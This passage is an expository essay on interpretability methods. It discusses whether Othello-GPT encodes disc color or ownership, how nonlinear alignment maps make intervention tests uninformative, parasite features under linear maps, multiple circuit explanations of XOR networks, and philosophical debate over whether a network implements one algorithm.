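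The rule for neuron 1393 is likewise short partly because "mine" and "theirs" already include the turn. Someone who prefers colors could define "mine" once, in terms of color and turn, and then state the rule just as briefly. For a single neuron, the definition might add as many words as it removes, but it shortens the full description if hundreds of neurons follow such rules. The argument from the weighted sum doesn't depend on vocabulary, because a neuron can't compute an exclusive-or of color and turn in a single weighted sum, however the rule is worded.

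Some neurons have no short description in terms of any features that researchers have tried. In layer 5 of Othello-GPT, the trees scored below the 70% threshold for 1,135 neurons. Some of these neurons may follow rules with five or more conditions, which a tree limited to four questions can't express. Others may make sense only as part of a group, or may respond to a variable that nobody included among the features. A tree's low score can't distinguish between these explanations.

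## What interventions leave undetermined

The result of an intervention test depends on how researchers encode the activations, much as the simplicity of a description depends on its vocabulary. The hypothetical test on the square E5 could separate color from ownership because it copied a coordinate along a fixed direction. If researchers are allowed to recode the activations before copying, the same network can pass the test for both variables.

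### One network, two successful maps

Take a network that stores a disc's ownership M and the player to move P as two coordinates, each +1 or −1. To test for ownership, a researcher copies M. To test for color, the researcher first replaces the pair (M, P) with (M × P, P). The first number is now the color C, and multiplying it by P again recovers M. After the researcher copies C from the source to the base and translates back, the base's ownership coordinate is

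M′ = C_source × P_base.

In the E5 example, the disc is black in the source and White is to move in the base, so M′ = (+1) × (−1) = −1. The disc becomes "theirs" for White, which makes it black, and White can now also play F6, as the color hypothesis predicts. The same calculation works for every pair of positions, so the network passes every test for color without a color coordinate. It also passes every test for ownership with the original coordinates.

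In tests like these, an algorithm is a set of causally linked variables. Each is either an input or computed from earlier variables, and the last is the output. The color algorithm computes the discs' colors and the player to move from the list of moves, then uses both to find the legal moves. The ownership algorithm finds the legal moves from ownership alone. An alignment map is an invertible function that turns a layer's activations into new coordinates and assigns some of those coordinates to the algorithm's variables. A map is perfect if its interchange intervention accuracy is 100%.

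Distributed alignment search, as its inventors used it, allows only rotations. The color map above is not a rotation, because it multiplies two coordinates.

### Any network and any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a far more general result. If any invertible function may serve as the alignment map, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm that meet five conditions:

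- The possible inputs form a list, finite or infinite, as sentences and digital images do.
- Different inputs give different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that the second condition holds almost surely for transformers with random weights, and the result of Nikolaou and colleagues supports it for trained ones. The third condition can fail in principle, since some language models have words in their vocabulary that they can never rank first, but this seems to be rare.

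The proof goes through the network layer by layer. The map first assigns new coordinates to every activation that an actual input can produce, chosen so that no two inputs share a value on any coordinate. This is always possible because the inputs can be listed and no list can contain all the real numbers. Any single coordinate then identifies the input, so the value of any variable can be looked up from it.

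Copying one coordinate from the source usually creates a combination that no real input produces. The network doesn't determine which activation such a combination should map to, so Sutter and colleagues can choose one. They work out what the algorithm would answer after the copy and pick an activation that makes the network give that answer. Infinitely many activations produce each answer, so they can keep the map invertible by using a different one for every combination. The map therefore amounts to a table of correct answers, and the network only has to turn the chosen activation into an output.

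The theorem is about a network's single top answer. It extends to lists of legal moves only if some activation produces each list that the algorithm requires. This condition seems realistic for Othello-GPT, because Li and colleagues' edits nearly always produced the right list, even for boards that no game can reach.

### Maps that work before training

Sutter and colleagues also trained alignment maps to see whether such maps can be found in practice. For the nonlinear maps, they used reversible neural networks, in which each output comes from only one input.

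The first experiment again used the task of deciding whether the pairs (w, x) and (y, z) are alike. With linear maps, accuracy for "w = x" dropped substantially in the third layer, which suggested that the variable was easiest to find earlier in the network. With a nonlinear map, accuracy was close to perfect in all three layers, so it no longer indicated where the variable was easiest to find. Even on networks with random weights, the most flexible maps exceeded 80% accuracy, compared with about 50% by chance.

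The nonlinear maps did not fit every variable. Accuracy for the identity of w stayed near 50% with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues think their maps were too small, because the activations seem to contain the identity of w. A map of limited size can therefore still fit one candidate better than another, even though a large enough map might fit both.

In the second task, a sentence names two people, and the model must complete it with the name of the one who receives something from the other. The algorithm's only intermediate variable is whether the giver is named first or second. Nonlinear maps matched this algorithm almost perfectly to language models with random weights and 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models never learned the task, but the maps still worked on them after training, though less well than before it.

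With more training, a less flexible map was enough. The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage, including before training. One- and two-layer maps became perfect only as training went on, and linear maps came close to perfect only for the fully trained model.

### Allowing only linear maps

Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers can learn nothing about a network from an intervention test unless they assume something about how the network encodes information. Researchers usually assume that it stores variables as directions. This assumption allows only linear maps, which excludes both the answer tables and the multiplication that produced color from ownership. In Othello-GPT, a linear map for ownership should pass the test and one for color should fail. But a network that stored color in a nonlinear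 format would also fail the linear test for color, so the conclusion drawn from the test depends on whether the assumption is correct.

Linear maps can also make a network appear to use a variable it doesn't use. Suppose one coordinate of a language model records the gender of a sentence's subject, −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman". Another controls the verb, which is "is" when the coordinate is negative and "are" when it is positive. Both subjects are singular, so their activations are (−1, −0.5) and (+1, −0.5). If we copy the coordinate along the diagonal between these two directions from the "woman" sentence to the "man" sentence, we add (1, 1) to the "man" activation. The result is (0, +0.5), so the model continues "The man" with "are". Gender seems to determine the number of the verb, although no part of the model connects the two.

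In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) call such a combination a parasite feature. They prove that an invertible linear map can always create one if some direction separates two groups of inputs cleanly enough and another direction steers the output. A rotation can also create one, under stricter conditions. They then produce the link between gender and verb number in a real language model, Pythia-1B.

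Their other main example is the carry in addition, a variable that researchers had seriously proposed. In 27 + 64, the ones digits sum to more than 9, so 1 is carried to the tens. Copying the variable from a sum without a carry should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone had failed to find a carry variable in Llama-3.1-8B, but a rotation followed by a linear map of just two coordinates succeeded. When Sutter and colleagues moved activations within those two coordinates, they found that one diagonal separated sums with a carry from sums without one, while movement along the other changed the answer. In ordinary subject-verb agreement, by contrast, the activations of singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

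Removing the two coordinates lowered the model's accuracy at addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of coordinates left it at 99.12% ± 0.13. The model therefore hardly depends on the two coordinates, although other parts may have compensated for their loss. The same kind of map could also make the carry signal change the answer by amounts other than 10, which correct addition never requires. The model may still have a carry variable in some nonlinear form.

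A parasite feature for color is unlikely in Othello-GPT. It would need a direction that separates black discs from white ones on both players' turns, and linear probes for color failed, which suggests that no such direction exists.

### Several explanations of a tiny network

A stricter rule would assign the algorithm's variables only to neurons or groups of neurons, without rotation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested how much this narrows the choice in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, and checked every possible assignment for two candidate algorithms. Many algorithms compute XOR. For instance, one checks that A or B is true but not both, and another checks separately for "A without B" and "B without A".

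Both candidates fit perfectly, in a total of 159 ways. Méloux and colleagues also searched in the other direction, starting from parts of the network that compute XOR on their own. They found 85 such parts, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations of the neurons in each.

The median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to 3,700 when the hidden layers went from two to five neurons. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered the number, up to about four gates.

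XOR has only four different inputs, apart from the noise that Méloux and colleagues added, so many descriptions agree on all of them. Othello has far more positions, which should rule out most accidental matches but cannot rule out a recoding that is correct in every position. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if a network and an algorithm agree under all corresponding interventions, this doesn't show where the network represents each variable.

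### Charging for complexity

Researchers could allow every map but prefer simple ones. For the network that stores M and P, the map for ownership needs no recoding, while the map for color needs a multiplication, so they would choose ownership. But they would also have to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide this, and researchers never agreed on one for probes either.

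In the name task, linear maps became more accurate as the model did. Sutter and colleagues take this as a reason to favor the linear account, but admit they cannot justify the preference formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, so they may have learned part of it themselves.

Simplicity is also a poor criterion for choosing between explanations that are almost equally simple. Méloux and colleagues ask whether one extra node is a good enough reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation, and in their experiments, selecting the simplest circuits did not narrow the candidates to one.

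The comparison with an untrained network, which already helps with rotations, also reveals the answer tables. It would not reveal the color map, because that map needs an ownership coordinate and so should fail in an untrained network, as a map for ownership would.

### Testing maps on new inputs

The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists for a given set of inputs, but not that anyone could learn it from examples or that it would work on other inputs. In experiments by Sutter and colleagues, the learned maps did work on test examples outside the training data, even in untrained networks, which they offer as evidence that such maps are not just extreme overfitting. But accuracy was low in the name task when the test sentences used names that never appeared in training. The maps had apparently learned which activations produce which names, which doesn't help with a new name.

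Testing with new names is therefore a good way to detect maps that memorize. It cannot show whether a probe has found color or ownership, because multiplying by the turn correctly converts one to the other in every game, old or new.

Forfeited turns could be an exception. Suppose the ownership coordinate stays correct after a forfeit, while the turn coordinate follows only the move number. Multiplying the two then gives the wrong color for every disc, so copying colors into those positions produces the wrong legal moves, while copying ownership still produces the right ones. New inputs can therefore distinguish a variable from its recoding if the third variable is sometimes wrong.

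### Which claims each kind of evidence supports

Researchers can check whether different kinds of evidence agree instead of relying on interventions alone. Joshi and colleagues sort the evidence by computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal questions, using the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests.

| Level | Question | A positive answer supports | It does not support |
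|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations predict refusal? | Refusal can be decoded from this layer | The layer represents or computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changes here affect refusal under the tested conditions | This is the mechanism of refusal, or it works on new attacks |
| Counterfactual | For one harmful request that the model answered, what change would have made it refuse? | This change would have caused a refusal in this case | The same change works on other requests |

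Researchers often claim more than their evidence supports. A sparse autoencoder's low reconstruction error shows that its features can rebuild the activations, but researchers may present the features as the model's own unique set of concepts. Removing a circuit can show that the model's behavior on certain prompts depends on it, but other circuits may matter too.

Joshi and colleagues also recommend stating which hypotheses the available evidence cannot distinguish. They call a set of such hypotheses an equivalence class. For Othello-GPT, color and ownership belong to the same class if the permitted maps can multiply by the turn, but not if the maps must be linear.

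Agreement between methods is weaker evidence if they share an assumption. A linear probe, an edit along a fixed vector and a search over rotations would all miss color information stored nonlinearly. The weights provide more independent evidence. Neurons take weighted sums by design, so the argument about neuron 1393 doesn't depend on assuming linear storage.

### Is there always a fact of the matter?

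If two variables are interchangeable for every later computation, it is unclear whether there is a fact about which one the network encodes. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect the theorem with an older problem in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if almost any mapping between physical and computational states counts, the claim that a physical system performs a given computation becomes trivial. David Chalmers replied that the system's parts and the causal links between them must match those of the computation. The theorem shows that even a requirement like this excludes very little if the parts may be recoded freely.

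Geiger and colleagues accept this consequence. In their account, a network implements an algorithm relative to a class of permitted maps. For someone who only wants to control one network on a fixed set of inputs, a perfect map is enough to predict what any intervention would do. By that standard, a network that stores M and P implements the color algorithm and the ownership algorithm equally well. Méloux and colleagues mention a similar case in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics assume different basic entities but make the same predictions.

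The argument for a further fact, beyond what interventions determine, starts with explaining how a network reaches its answer. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a circuit that checks whether w = x, checks whether y = z, and compares the results. A second circuit also checks whether w = x, but computes the final answer directly from all four objects. Whether y = z follows from its first check and its final answer, much as color follows from ownership and the turn. The second circuit therefore implements the first after recoding, even though it never checks y = z separately.

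Many people would deny that the second circuit really uses the first one's method. Geiger and colleagues trace this intuition to what makes an explanation good. A child who solves the task by comparing each pair should manage with new objects, such as arrows pointing up or down, as soon as the child can tell them apart. An explanation in terms of variables the system actually uses should also help predict what it will learn from further training. A map that only gives the right outputs on familiar inputs does not help with such predictions.

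A representation must also be capable of being wrong. Suppose a network nearly always follows a simple algorithm but makes one mistake. A more complicated algorithm with the mistake built in would fit the network better, and under that description the network would make no mistake. To call it an error, we need a reason other than fit to prefer the simpler description.

For Othello-GPT, the question is easier than it first appears, because color and ownership are interchangeable only for a component that can multiply by the turn. A single neuron cannot do this, so its weights determine which of the two it reads, regardless of the alignment map.

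A network trained only on positions with Black to move would be a harder case. "Black" and "mine" would then describe the same coordinate, and either label would fit how later parts of the network use it. A researcher could show the network a position with White to move and see which label the coordinate matches. Geiger and colleagues' emphasis on new inputs suggests treating the result as evidence about what the network had learned. Someone interested only in the original positions could reply that the result shows how the network happens to behave in a situation it never had to handle, and that before the test neither label was more correct than the other.
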